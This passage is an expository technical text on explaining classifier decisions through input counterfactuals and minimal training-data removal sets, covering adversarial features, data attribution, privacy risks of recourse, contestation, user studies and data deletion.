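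Removing an image by switching off half of the networks can change a picture even if that image had no influence. This could hide a small real effect when one ranks training images by how much their removal matters. In a check with 384 training images, Dai and Gifford found that removal by this method agreed with visual similarity about as often as removal by retraining did, but they did not repeat the check with thousands of images. The unchanged pictures are stronger evidence, because they stayed the same despite the loss of both the networks and the data.

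Feldman and Zhang found that most influential pairs looked alike, which is compatible with Dai and Gifford's finding that, in large training sets, most images that looked alike had little influence. A similar training image matters if few others could replace it, which is less likely in a large collection of digits than among rare kinds of bobsled. Dai and Gifford removed only one image or group at a time, so a larger set of similar images might still have been necessary, as with the fifty identical supporters in the nearest-neighbour example.

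### Fragile features that help a classifier

An input counterfactual for a photograph often looks like meaningless noise, but it may still reveal something the classifier learned. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that many adversarial examples exploit patterns that help to predict the class but that people can't see. They define a feature as any function $f$ that assigns a number to an image, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. With labels $y = \pm 1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

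$$\mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,] > 0$$

A useful feature is fragile (their word is "non-robust") if the worst small change $\delta$ to each image makes that correlation negative:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min_{\delta}\, y f(x + \delta)\big] < 0$$

To test whether such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues altered each CIFAR-10 training image slightly so that a standard network assigned it to another class, then labelled it with that class. A picture labelled "cat" might still look like a dog. They trained new networks on these images and tested them on ordinary ones. Accuracy was 63.3% when they chose the new classes at random, compared with 95.3% for normal training and 10% for guessing. It was still 43.7% when they relabelled every image of a class in the same way, for instance all dogs as cats, so that a network relying on the visible features would choose the wrong class.

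The tiny changes must therefore have contained information about real cats. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that an explanation can't be both faithful to the model and meaningful to people while the model relies on such features. If they are right, a counterfactual that looks like noise can be correct, and a search restricted to realistic images may miss a pattern the model uses.

Adversarial examples may have more than one cause. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) separate attacks that use predictive features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit quirks of one trained network. To tell them apart, they trained four more networks in the same way from different random starting points. They measured how much an attack changed the average output of these four, relative to the typical difference between real images of the two classes. A value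 near 1 means that the other networks also classify the altered image as the new class, while a value near 0 means that the attack works only on the original network.

The smallest attacks included the largest share of bugs. When attacks could change each pixel value by at most 1/255 of its range, 64% of the successful ones scored below 0.1. This share fell to 40% at 3/255, 15% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. Two other tests support the distinction. Crawford and colleagues built attacks that did not affect the other networks, and slightly cropping, rotating or recolouring the image restored the correct answer 86% of the time, compared with 5% for ordinary attacks. When they repeated the relabelling experiment with these bugs, the new networks did about as well as guessing, at 11% and 8%.

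This is a problem for input counterfactuals, because a search for the smallest change favours the changes most likely to be bugs. Such a change shows that this particular network is sensitive to it, but not that the network learned the feature from the data. Running the altered image through a few networks trained from other random seeds takes little compute and helps check whether the change is a bug. Crawford and colleagues warn that bugs and predictive features probably form a continuum, and that their measure may fail where training runs differ widely.

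Researchers also disagree about how useful the fragile features are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that if these features were as useful as ordinary ones, a network should be able to learn good general-purpose representations from them alone. Part of the dispute concerns images from which Ilyas and colleagues had tried to remove the fragile features. In Crawford and colleagues' replication, a network trained normally on such images got 2% right under attacks of 8/255, while a network trained to resist attacks got 62%. Crawford and colleagues found that the normally trained network had still learned fragile features from the filtered images. The data therefore don't determine which features a model learns, so even a complete list of the examples behind a prediction would not identify the feature the model learned from them.

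### Combining the two kinds of evidence

Several researchers have tried to find the relevant features within the training examples that influence a prediction. In *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021) ranked training texts by their estimated influence on a prediction, then highlighted the words that gave each text its influence. They were looking for artefacts, which are patterns that predict the label in the training data but have nothing to do with the real task.

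One artefact was the numerical rating that some film reviews contain, such as "8/10". Pezeshkpour and colleagues trained a classifier on 5,000 reviews and tested it on 100 that included a rating. Replacing a high rating with a very low one, or a low rating with a very high one, reversed 38% of the predictions, so the classifier was using the rating. Methods that highlight words in the test review placed a rating among the top five words in up to 78% of cases. The best combined method did so in 99% of cases, but other combinations did so in as few as 48%.

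Combining the two kinds of explanation has a clearer advantage when the artefact is a relation between words. Some classifiers decide that one sentence follows from another just because they share words. In the test examples, every word of the second sentence also appeared in the first, so highlighting words in those examples could not reveal the pattern. The training examples also contained words that did not overlap. The best combined method gave the highest score to an overlapping word in 81% of cases, compared with 17% for random choice.

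Pezeshkpour and colleagues also planted artefacts in film reviews and asked nine graduate students to find them from ten misclassified reviews at a time. The students identified 4% of the artefacts when they saw only influential training reviews, 32% when they saw highlighted words in the test review, and 47% with the combined method. With only nine participants, it is hard to tell whether the combined method was better than highlighted words. Students using the combined method also tried about 29 inputs of their own on the classifier, compared with 22 for highlighted words and six for training reviews, so their higher score may partly reflect the extra testing. The very low score for training reviews is more convincing, and fits the watermark example, where the analyst had to guess what the pictures in the removal set had in common.

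Bacha and George apply the same idea to images. They score a training image by whether learning from it would change the network's parameters in a similar direction to learning from the test image. They then map how each pixel of the training image affects that score. In one test, a training photograph contained a person and a dog. The map highlighted the person when the test image showed a person, and the dog when it showed a dog. They also checked their maps by masking parts of training images and retraining, much like erasing the watermark in the example above.

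In that example, their exact formula divides the score of 0.16 among the training pictures and their features. Each of the thirty close-ups contributes 0.025, all of it through the watermark, so the formula identifies both the pictures and the feature. It doesn't give the removal-set size, which is sixteen. Dividing 0.16 by 0.025 would suggest seven, which is too low because the remaining close-ups make up for much of the contribution of the removed ones.

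Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose a common framework for explanations based on input features, training data and a model's internal components. They argue that researchers in all three areas use the same techniques: removing something and observing the effect, using gradients, and fitting a simple linear model to the results of many such tests. Datamodels, for instance, closely resemble LIME, a method that fits a linear function to a model's outputs as features of one input are added and removed.

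The shared mathematics makes it easier to transfer methods between areas, but their answers aren't interchangeable. Zhang and colleagues leave open when the explanations should support or contradict each other. They also discuss the opposing view that the areas have different purposes and have benefited from developing separately. The watermark example supports part of each position, because the same two weights determine both explanations, but one couldn't work out the number sixteen from the erased watermark, or the reverse.

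### What input distances reveal about the training set

An input counterfactual can also reveal whether a person's record was in the training data. Training tends to push the decision boundary away from the training examples, so a training record may lie further from the boundary than a similar record that wasn't used in training. *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Recourse* (Pawelczyk, Lakkaraju and Neel, 2023) describes an attack based on this difference. The attacker receives a person's record and one counterfactual for it, measures the distance between them, and guesses that the record was in the training set if the distance is large. In a stronger version, the attacker first trains other models on similar data to learn what distances to expect for a record that was not in the training set.

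The attack's success varied widely across datasets. With Wachter's search method and neural networks trained on 5,000 records, a training record had a larger distance than an outside record 59% of the time on a home-loan dataset. On income and hospital data the figure was about 50%, no better than chance. The attack worked much better on artificial data with thousands of features, where the model could fit its training examples more closely.

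The direction of the effect also depended on the search method. With C-CHVAE, which searches with a generative model, the successful attacks treated a *short* distance as the sign of a training record. Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest this is because generative models tend to produce outputs close to their training examples. With C-CHVAE on the home-loan data, the stronger attack identified 5% of the training records while wrongly flagging 1% of the others.

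Differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can affect a result, provides a guaranteed defence. If the whole procedure for producing counterfactuals satisfies it with parameter $\varepsilon$, an attacker's accuracy, averaged equally over training and outside records, can't exceed

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1 - e^{-\varepsilon}}{2}$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the limit is about 55%. Pawelczyk and colleagues warn that this protection can make the model less accurate and may move the boundary so that people need larger changes to reverse a decision.

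## Comparing the two measures on the same predictions

Input distance and removal-set size both measure how fragile a prediction is, meaning how close it came to being different. The two nearest-neighbour cases show that the measures can rank predictions in opposite orders. A first-order approximation explains why they should still tend to agree, and what makes them differ.

### One margin, two sensitivities

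Let $m$ be the margin, measured on the model's raw score $f$. The distance formula for a linear classifier, margin divided by steepness, also holds approximately for other models if the score's gradient changes little on the way to the boundary:

$$D \approx \frac{m}{\|\nabla_x f\|}$$

For the training data, let $u_1 \ge u_2 \ge \dots$ be the amounts by which removing each supporting example would lower the score. If these effects add up, the removal-set size is

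$$K \approx \min\{k : u_1 + \dots + u_k \ge m\}$$

This is the shortcut that Ilyas and colleagues apply to datamodel weights. Both formulas contain the margin, but the sensitivities in them are different.

Suppose the margin is 2 and the gradient has length 4, so the input distance is 0.5. If the two most influential training examples have influences of 1.5 and 0.6, removing both lowers the score by 2.1 and reverses the prediction. If every supporting example instead has an influence of 0.02, reversing the prediction takes a hundred removals, but the input distance is still 0.5. A gradient of length 0.1 would raise the distance to 20 without changing either removal set.

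A larger margin increases both measures. If the margin doubles to 4 and the sensitivities stay the same, the input distance doubles to 1 and the number of removals doubles from 100 to 200. When two examples have large influences and the rest have influences of 0.02 each, the removal set grows from 2 to 97, because 95 of the other examples must also be removed to cover the remaining 1.9.

How closely the measures agree across many predictions depends on how much the margin varies compared with the sensitivities. For simplicity, suppose that each prediction's supporting examples all have the same influence $u$, so $K = m/u$. If the margin, the gradient length and $u$ vary independently from one prediction to another, and their logarithms have variances $V_m$, $V_g$ and $V_u$, the correlation between $\log D$ and $\log K$ is

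$$\frac{V_m}{\sqrt{(V_m + V_g)(V_m + V_u)}}$$

The correlation is 0.5 if all three variances are equal, and 0.8 if the margin's variance is four times each of the others. It is higher if the two sensitivities tend to rise together, for instance if predictions for unusual inputs are both easy to change by altering the input and dependent on a few training examples.

### Set size and confidence in logistic regression

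Yang and colleagues plotted removal-set size against how far the predicted probability was from 0.5. They present this as a comparison with the model's confidence, but for logistic regression it is also a comparison with input distance. The gradient of the score is the weight vector $w$, which is the same for every input. With a threshold of 0.5, the Euclidean distance to the boundary is therefore

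$$D = \frac{1}{\|w\|}\left|\ln\frac{p}{1-p}\right|$$

where $p$ is the predicted probability. This distance grows as $p$ moves away from 0.5 in either direction, so ranking the test examples by $|p - 0.5|$ gives the same order as ranking them by distance. Any disagreement between the two measures must come from the training data, because the sensitivity to the input never varies.

Yang and colleagues report that removal-set size and confidence are correlated but give no coefficient. They also found many moderately or highly confident predictions with small removal sets. These inputs were relatively far from the boundary, yet their predictions depended on few training examples.

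The search method probably exaggerates the correlation, because it adds up estimated changes in the probability rather than in the score. Near the original prediction, a small change in the score changes the probability by only $p(1-p)$ times as much, which is 0.0099 when $p = 0.99$. The method therefore keeps adding examples until their estimated effects on the score total $0.49/0.0099$, or about 49, although a change of 4.6 would bring the probability down to 0.5. For $p = 0.9$, the two figures are 4.4 and 2.2, and for $p = 0.6$ they are almost equal. As a result, confident predictions tend to get removal sets that are too large. Sometimes the method finds no set, and the prediction is missing from the plot. The small sets found for confident predictions are more convincing, because this error makes them harder to find.

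The match with input distance holds for changes to the features, but not for edits to the text. In a bag-of-words model, the nearest point on the boundary may contain a fraction of a word, and with BERT features it may not correspond to any text. The number of words that must be deleted to reverse a prediction also depends on the words' weights as well as the margin. If two reviews each have a margin of 2, deleting one word with a weight of 2.5 reverses the first, but the second needs seven deletions if its strongest words each have a weight of 0.3.

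In *Relabel Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction*, an earlier version of the relabelling study, Yang and Yu (2023) made the same kind of plot for sets of examples to relabel. Set size was highly correlated with the predicted probability for movie reviews, but some apparently confident hate-speech predictions had small sets. The threshold for hate speech was 0.25, so distance from 0.5 is a misleading measure of confidence there. Probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8 are equally far from 0.5, but on the raw score the first is 0.29 from the threshold and the second is 2.48 from it. Some of the apparently confident predictions may therefore have been close to the threshold.

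Yang and Yu also trained a classifier to detect lung opacity in chest X-rays, after reversing different shares of the training labels:

| Labels reversed | Accuracy | Average number of examples to relabel |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 444 |
| 10% | 0.84 | 82 |
| 20% | 0.82 | 38 |
| 30% | 0.79 | 19 |

The averages cover test images whose predictions changed after relabelling at every noise level. As noise increased, set size fell sharply while accuracy hardly changed, so set size appears to be a much more sensitive sign of bad labels. But wrong labels also make a model less confident. If 30% of labels are wrong at random, a well-calibrated model gives even a clear case a probability of only about 0.7. That is a margin of 0.85, compared with 2.2 at 10% noise, so the smaller sets may partly reflect smaller margins. Input distance need not fall with the margin. If the noise shrank all of a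 logistic regression's weights by the same factor, the margin and the gradient would shrink by that factor too, and the boundary would not move.

### Evidence from neural networks

No published study seems to have measured both the input distance and the removal-set size for the same neural-network predictions. Several studies have compared one of these measures, or a similar one, with a related quantity.

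Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, tested how well the margin predicts input distance. They used 32 CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks, nearly all trained to resist adversarial attacks, and estimated the distance to the boundary for 10,000 test images. They compared the images' rankings by distance and by margin using Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair of images and 0 if they agree on half. For 30 of the networks, $\tau$ was between 0.68 and 0.85, and for the other two it was 0.28 and 0.43. The median for CIFAR-10 was 0.74, so the image with the larger margin was also farther from the boundary in about 87% of pairs.

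In most of these networks, sensitivity to the input varied too little to change the ranking much. If the removal-set sizes ranked the images very differently, the training data would be the main reason, as in logistic regression. The distances are upper limits found by an attack and measured as the largest change to any pixel value. The result may not extend to ordinary networks, where Ngnawé and colleagues expect distances to mean less because almost every image is close to the boundary.

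Black and Fredrikson (2021), in *Leave-one-out Unfairness*, examined how often removing a single training example changes a prediction. For most of their five datasets, they removed each of 100 randomly chosen examples in turn and retrained. At least one removal changed the prediction for about 7% of the people in a German credit dataset and 10% in a census dataset used to predict income. On most of the datasets, a substantial share of the changed predictions had a confidence above 0.9. Linear models had far fewer changed predictions on most datasets, and on all but one dataset, those predictions had probabilities between 0.4 and 0.6.

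The linear result fits the first-order formula, because an example with a small influence can reverse only predictions with a small margin. The neural-network result is harder to interpret. Black and Fredrikson fixed the random seeds and the starting parameters, but removing an example can still change which of the remaining examples are grouped together at each training step, and some of the reversals may come from that change. In *Distribution Density, Tails, and Outliers in Machine Learning* (2019), Carlini, Erlingsson and Papernot trained many MNIST networks, each without one training example, and found no statistically significant effect on individual test predictions.

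Black and Fredrikson also found that adversarial training could make up to five times as many predictions change when one training example was removed. Randomised smoothing usually made no difference. They conclude that robustness to input changes and robustness to data changes are not inherently tied. Under the first-order formulas, adversarial training could increase the input distance while shrinking the removal set. If it lowered the margin from 2 to 1 and the gradient length from 4 to 1, the input distance would double from 0.5 to 1. With influences of 0.02, the removal set would halve from 100 to 50. The two measures could still be positively correlated across each network's predictions.

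Carlini and colleagues came closest to comparing the two measures directly. They used an adversarial attack to measure each image's distance to the decision boundary. They also trained a network on one set of images, continued its training on a separate set, and measured how much its output changed for each image in the first set. On MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, outputs tended to change more for images closer to the boundary. Carlini and colleagues suggest that both tests measure distance to the boundary, the first by moving the image and the second by moving the boundary.

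Their second test replaces all the training data at once, so it doesn't measure removal-set size and can't distinguish a prediction that depends on two examples from one that depends on a hundred. Each image was also in the original training set, so part of the change may come from the network forgetting that image.

On ImageNet, distance to the boundary was most closely related to the networks' confidence and to how much different networks agreed. On MNIST, confidence was less informative because most images got a probability of at least 0.999. Networks classified the digit 1 with very high confidence, but a small change to the image was enough to reverse the prediction.

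Other researchers have compared memorisation with the curvature of the loss around a training image, which measures how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the image changes. *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples* (2023) reports a high cosine similarity between curvature and Feldman and Zhang's memorisation scores. But cosine similarity can be high even when two measures rank images in opposite orders, as with the scores (1, 2) and (2, 1), which have a similarity of 0.8. *Unveiling Privacy, Memorization, and Input Curvature Links* (2024) groups CIFAR-100 and ImageNet images by memorisation score and plots the highest curvature in each group, so the plot doesn't show any strongly memorised images with low curvature.

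*Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) found lower average curvature after training an image generator without the ten most memorised of its 1,024 training images. The average may have fallen partly because it no longer included those ten images.

These studies examine how removing an image from the training data affects the way the model treats that same image, not the smallest removal set for a new input. But they suggest that the two sensitivities may rise together for unusual examples. If so, input distance and removal-set size would be correlated even among predictions with the same margin.

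### Designing a paired experiment

A fair test would use the same test images and trained networks for both measures, and both would have to refer to the same event. Ilyas and colleagues count an already misclassified image as needing no removals, although it may be far from the boundary. Measuring a change from the predicted class in both cases avoids this mismatch. It would also help to record the new class, because changing pixels might change the prediction from "cat" to "dog" while removing training images changes it to "frog". Distances and removal sets would be easier to compare if both were measured for one chosen alternative class.

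The experiment also needs repeated training runs, because random variation weakens a correlation even when the underlying quantities agree perfectly. The input distance should be an average over several networks trained on the full data, just as the removal search averages margins. If repeated measurements of input distance correlate at 0.8 with each other, and those of removal-set size at 0.5, the highest correlation to expect between the two measures is $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.5}$, or about 0.63. Comparing the results from two halves of the runs would show how large this effect is.

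The most informative comparison is between predictions with equal margins. One can group images by margin, or calculate a partial correlation, which estimates how far two quantities agree after allowing for a third:

$$r_{DK \cdot m} = \frac{r_{DK} - r_{Dm}\, r_{Km}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{Dm}^2)(1 - r_{Km}^2)}}$$

Suppose the margin has a correlation of 0.9 with input distance and 0.8 with removal-set size. A correlation of 0.72 between the two measures would then give a partial correlation of zero, because the margin would account for the whole correlation. A correlation of 0.8 would leave a partial correlation of about 0.31. This comparison doesn't work with Euclidean distance in a two-class linear model, because equal margins always mean equal distances there.

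A poor search can distort the ranking of the predictions. According to *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (2019), minimising the loss within a distance limit may find an adversarial example far from the original image, so the search should minimise the distance itself. For removal sets, the way the training examples are ranked matters a great deal, as the results with 10,000 and 300,000 networks showed. Repeating each search with a second method would show whether the order of the predictions depends on the method.

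If retraining doesn't confirm any removal set of up to 1,280 images for a prediction, the prediction should stay in the analysis with its removal set size recorded as "more than 1,280". Leaving such predictions out would exclude many of the most robust ones and could hide a correlation between the two measures.

Finding the removal sets would take far more computing than finding the boundary points. *Interpreting Neural Networks Using Flip Points* (2019) reports finding the closest boundary point for a CIFAR-10 image in under a second on a laptop. At one second per search, 300 images and 20 networks would take 100 minutes, although larger networks could take longer. The removal sets would require training 54,000 networks, with 160 per image for the guided search and 20 more per image to confirm the result. At about 34 seconds per network, twice the time it takes to train on half of CIFAR-10,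 this would take roughly 510 hours on one A100 processor. Ilyas and colleagues have published their fitted datamodels, so nobody would need to train the original 300,000 networks again.

A smaller experiment could use the bag-of-words classifiers for text. The input measure would be the smallest number of words whose deletion changes the prediction. Sorting the words by weight gives this number exactly, and it can differ between texts with the same margin. The search for training examples to remove should add up their effects on the score instead of the probability. Retraining a logistic regression to check each set takes little computing. This experiment would compare deleted words with deleted training examples at equal margin, but it wouldn't show whether the relationship holds in neural networks.

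## What a person affected by a decision can do with each explanation

An input counterfactual shows a refused applicant what to change in their own case. Researchers call this recourse, and it leaves the original decision standing. A removal set points to other people's records instead, and may give the applicant grounds for contestation, which means disputing the decision and asking the institution to change it. In everyday English, "recourse" covers both, and Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024) warn in *Explanation Hacking* that the familiar word can make recourse in the technical sense sound fairer than it is.

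### Disputing the training data

Yang and colleagues propose using removal sets to contest predictions, and give the example of a film review. The review praises a film for rising above its plot of "sex drugs and show tunes", but their classifier labelled it negative. Removing one of the 6,920 training reviews would have reversed the prediction. That review dismisses a different film as a "pureed melange of sex psychology drugs and philosophy". The two reviews share little beyond a few words, which Yang and colleagues say may be a reason to overturn the prediction.

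Another hypothetical case is a student who disputes a low grade from an automated essay grader. In the paper's data, a classifier did not give an A to an essay about a brave cyclist, although the human grade was an A. The classifier would have given the A if it had been retrained without one essay, which discussed the mood of a memoir and had received a lower grade. The student could argue that the memoir essay has nothing to do with cycling and should not have affected the result.

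This argument is weaker than it looks, because neither training example seems wrong. The "melange" review is negative, and nothing suggests that the memoir essay deserved a better grade. The student can only say that the memoir essay is irrelevant, but many of the other 11,677 training essays may be just as irrelevant to an essay about a cyclist. Excluding only the one that hurts this student would mean choosing the data to get the desired grade. A rule such as "train only on essays that answer the same question" would be fairer, but it could remove thousands of essays, and the grade might not change.

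In both examples, the true label shows that the model made a mistake. A student in a real dispute has no such proof. A correct prediction can also depend on a single training example. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the examples their method finds may not be faulty, and that a person has to judge them.

Proving an error in a removal set may not be enough to change the decision. Suppose that one of the five defaults in the crude lender's file of eight loans was in fact repaid. Correcting the record leaves four defaults and four repaid loans, and the lender still refuses. If two were wrong, correcting them would leave three defaults and five repaid loans, and the lender would approve. A fair test is therefore to use the removal set as a guide to possible errors, correct those that are proven, and retrain.

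A removal set may also lead the person to look for errors in the wrong place. If one of the five defaults is wrong, six of the ten minimal removal sets contain it and four do not. A lender that chooses which set to disclose could pick one without the error.

Many removal sets are also too large for one person to check. In the text experiments, even the smaller sets averaged more than a hundred examples. For essays, the search rarely found a set. It often fails to reverse predictions of the more common class, so many of the sets it did find may belong to students who already had the top grade and had nothing to dispute.

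Loan records are also private. To dispute the twelve past loans behind a refusal, an applicant would need to see twelve other people's incomes, debts and repayment histories. Even with the names removed, the remaining details might identify someone. An independent auditor could inspect the records instead, but the applicant would have to trust the auditor's judgement.

Yang and colleagues also sympathise with a more basic objection, that institutions should not use classifiers for decisions that people would need to contest in this way. They think contesting a decision may still be useful when less is at stake.

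### Objections to recourse

Recourse avoids these problems because it concerns only the applicant's own case. Its defenders argue that it helps people plan their lives, since they learn what would lead to a different decision. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh reply that advice chosen because it is practical can hide the real reason for a decision.

In one paper's hypothetical example, a bank refuses a loan to a 65-year-old, mainly because of the applicant's age. Two counterfactuals are true. The bank would have approved the loan if the applicant had been five to ten years younger, and it would also have approved it if the applicant had $50,000 less debt and earned $20,000 more a year. The applicant could act only on the second, so a system designed for recourse would give that one. But the first would reveal that the bank relied on age, which might be grounds for a legal challenge. Input counterfactuals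 can therefore also help people contest decisions, provided that the search does not discard the ones nobody can act on.

Sullivan and Kasirzadeh make three main objections:

- **Recourse can shift responsibility.** They compare it to a landlord whose building burned because of illegal materials, and who tells the tenants that the fire would not have spread if they had kept no furniture or books along the walls. This may be true, but it directs attention away from the landlord.
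- **It relies on hidden assumptions.** Advice to pay off $50,000 of debt assumes that the applicant can do so in a reasonable time. Advice to cut "non-essential" spending assumes that donations to a church are not essential.
- **It invites "explanation hacking".** A search may produce thousands of counterfactuals for one decision, so a company can pick one that hides a bias, much as a researcher can try many analyses and publish the one that gives a significant result.

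They conclude that explanations should aim first at understanding, by identifying the features that mattered most. But identifying those features also requires choosing among counterfactuals, and they concede that there is no single objective measure of which is closest. Their third objection applies equally to removal sets, because the lender can pick an error-free set. Their first objection seems to be mainly about giving recourse alone, and a bank could tell the 65-year-old both which features mattered most and how to get a different decision.

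Another difficulty is that changing one feature may change others. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, say that counterfactuals show people where they need to get to, but not how to get there. For example, the lender that awards 6 points per £1,000 of income and 2 per year at the same address would approve an applicant who scores −90 if their income rose by £15,000. But if the applicant has to move house for a job that pays this much more, and so loses five years at the address, the move takes away 10 points and the lender refuses again. Karimi and colleagues therefore propose searching for the smallest set of actions that would change the decision, using a causal model to predict what else each action would change.

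### User studies

In *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (2018), Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues asked people in the UK to judge fictional automated decisions, such as a refused loan or a denied promotion. They tested four styles of explanation. The "sensitivity" style stated how much each input would have to differ to change the decision. The "case-based" style described the most similar person in the training data. For example, when a driver called Sarah did not qualify for the cheapest insurance, the explanation described Claire, a customer of similar age and driving habits who had an accident the following year. The other two styles listed how much each input counted, or gave statistics for people in the same demographic groups.

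In the first study, 19 people each discussed 15 cases in a laboratory. One participant approved of a sensitivity explanation for a refused loan because it offered alternatives, such as £2,000 more income or a smaller loan. Another found the precise figures arbitrary and "mean". Participants objected to case-based explanations on the grounds that one person's poor performance does not mean a similar person will perform badly. They made this objection without knowing how the model worked, and it resembles the argument that Yang and colleagues suggest for the student.

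Two online studies measured how explanation style affects ratings of fairness, understanding and whether the person deserved the outcome. In the first, 325 people were split into five groups of 65, each of which saw 12 cases with a single style or no explanation. Differences between the scenarios obscured any effect of the explanations. In the second, 65 people saw the same applicant turned down by four lenders or insurers, each giving a different style of explanation, and style did affect the ratings. Binns and colleagues conclude that there may be no best style. A refused applicant usually gets only one explanation, so the first study's result is probably closer to real life.

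Other studies also do not clearly show which kind of explanation is better. *EUCA* (2021) describes an experiment by Cai and colleagues with 1,150 lay users of an online drawing game in which the system tried to guess what they had drawn. Users who saw similar examples felt they understood the system better and rated it as more capable. Counterfactual examples did not always improve these opinions, because they exposed the system's limitations and sometimes confused people.

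*Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022) reviews several comparisons. In one, counterfactuals affected people's responses more than case-based explanations and two more general kinds of explanation, although the test used few materials. In another, people predicted an app's decisions better with counterfactuals than with causal explanations or no explanation. In a third, neither counterfactuals nor examples improved people's predictions compared with no explanation.

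An explanation should not always improve people's opinion of the system. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, reports an experiment in which people gave their lowest fairness ratings to sensitivity and case-based explanations when these exposed a bias in the model. This counts in favour of both types for someone who wants to contest a decision.

These results provide little evidence about removal sets. Binns and colleagues showed people the most similar training case, but leaving that case out of training might not have changed the decision. The studies also measured opinions or predictions, not whether people managed to overturn a decision or follow the advice. *Comparables XAI* (2026) combines the two approaches by showing a similar example and the changes that connect it to the case in question.

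### When deleted data voids recourse

Recourse is advice about a particular model, and the lender may replace that model before the applicant has acted. One reason is that laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation let people have their data deleted. Some legal scholars argue that continuing to use a model trained on the deleted data could be illegal, so the lender may have to retrain. Retraining moves the decision boundary, so the new model may reject an applicant who has done everything the lender asked.

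For example, the invented lender that fitted a line to 14 past cases multiplies an applicant's single feature by 28 and approves anyone who scores at least 20.5. It refuses an applicant with a feature value of 0.5, who scores 14, and the nearest counterfactual raises the feature to 0.732. Before the applicant reapplies, one of the two people in pair B asks the lender to delete their record. Refitting the line without that record lowers the multiplier to 24.8, so the applicant scores only 18.2 at 0.732 and the lender refuses again. Everyone else it refused had the same target of 0.732, so the deletion voids their recourse too.

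Pawelczyk, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *On the Trade-Off between Actionable Explanations and the Right to be Forgotten*, measure the damage in two ways. Let $x'$ be the recourse under the original model $f$. After the deletion of a set $S$, let $f_{-S}$ be the retrained model and $x'_{-S}$ the new recourse. The two measures are

$$\Delta = |f(x') - f_{-S}(x')|, \qquad \Phi = \|x' - x'_{-S}\|$$

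The first, outcome instability, is the change in the score of someone who followed the old advice. If the model outputs only 0 or 1, outcome instability is 1 when the recourse fails and 0 when it still works. The second, action instability, is the distance between the old advice and the new. In the example, outcome instability is 2.3, and action instability is 0.094 because the target moves from 0.732 to 0.826.

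For least-squares regression, they prove that deleting any one training example can change the score by at most

$$\Delta \le \|x'\| \cdot \max_i \|d_i\|$$

The leverage formula gives $d_i$, the exact change in the weights after removing example $i$. The change in score is the product $d_i \cdot x'$, so the bound follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. In the example, the largest change in the weight is 3.17, so the bound is $0.732 \times 3.17 = 2.3$. The bound is exact with a single feature but usually loose with more, because $d_i$ and $x'$ rarely point in the same direction.

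The bound also implies that a recourse can be protected by making it exceed the threshold by more than this amount, since no single deletion can then void it. Pawelczyk and colleagues derive a similar bound for action instability, which also grows with the largest $d_i$.

To study several deletions, they search for the training examples whose removal would void the most recourse. The search has four steps:

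1. Delete each training example in turn and refit the model.
2. Count how many people's recourse fails under each refitted model.
3. Permanently delete the example that causes the most failures.
4. Repeat with the remaining examples.

Finding the best set exactly is NP-hard. Like the adaptive search for removal sets, this search can miss groups of near-duplicates, so the true worst case may be worse than the one it finds.

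In their main experiments, Pawelczyk and colleagues tested Wachter's search and other recourse methods on two datasets, one on US law students and one on home-equity credit, and deleted up to 14 training records. Deleting about five records invalidated up to 95% of the recourse for linear models, and deleting about nine did the same for a formula that describes very wide neural networks.

For the same 95%, the abstract gives a figure of only two deletions, and the list of contributions in the introduction gives only one deletion. All these figures are maxima over different combinations of data, model and method, so they can all be true. The figures of five and nine are safer to quote because only they come with a stated type of model.

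The models in the main experiments also predicted a numerical score rather than a class. People with predictions below the median counted as needing recourse, and their recourse counted as void if their score fell back below the median after the deletions. Since the search for recourse aims for the median itself, the new score may exceed it only slightly, and a small shift in the model can then void the recourse. This probably explains part of the 95%. In further tests with classifiers, including logistic regression and a small neural network, the chosen deletions also voided more recourse than random ones, often by up to 75 percentage points.

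These are worst cases, because people who ask for deletion don't coordinate to do the most damage. In the main experiments, deleting examples at random voided much less recourse than deleting the chosen ones. Linear models were more vulnerable than wide networks to the worst deletions but slightly less vulnerable to random ones. Pawelczyk and colleagues also tried leaving the 15 most critical examples out of training from the start, but this reduced the share of voided recourse by at most six percentage points.

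Contesting a decision can cause the same harm as requesting deletion. If the student persuades the school to drop the memoir essay and retrain the grader, other students' grades may change, and so may the advice they received. The school could avoid this by changing only the disputed grade, but the grader would still reflect an essay that the school had agreed to disregard.

### Recourse that survives deletions

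Krishna, Ma and Lakkaraju (*Towards Bridging the Gaps*, 2023) search for the nearest altered input that would still be approved after removing *any* $k$ training examples. Checking this directly would require a separate model for every possible set of $k$ examples, so they use influence functions instead. For each candidate input, they estimate how much removing each training example would lower its score, then subtract the $k$ largest reductions from the score. The result must be at least the approval threshold plus a safety allowance $\delta$.

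For logistic regression, a suitable $\delta$ provably makes the recourse safe against every removal of $k$ examples, if such recourse exists. The extra distance is at most a constant times $k/n$, where $n$ is the number of training examples. Protection against ten removals should therefore add little distance with 100,000 examples, but might add a lot with 200.

The following table compares the average distance that people had to move under Wachter's method and under the robust one.

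| Dataset | Logistic regression, Wachter | Logistic regression, robust | Neural network, Wachter | Neural network, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 0.82 | 1.35 | 1.18 | 2.76 |
| Bail decisions | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 3.07 |
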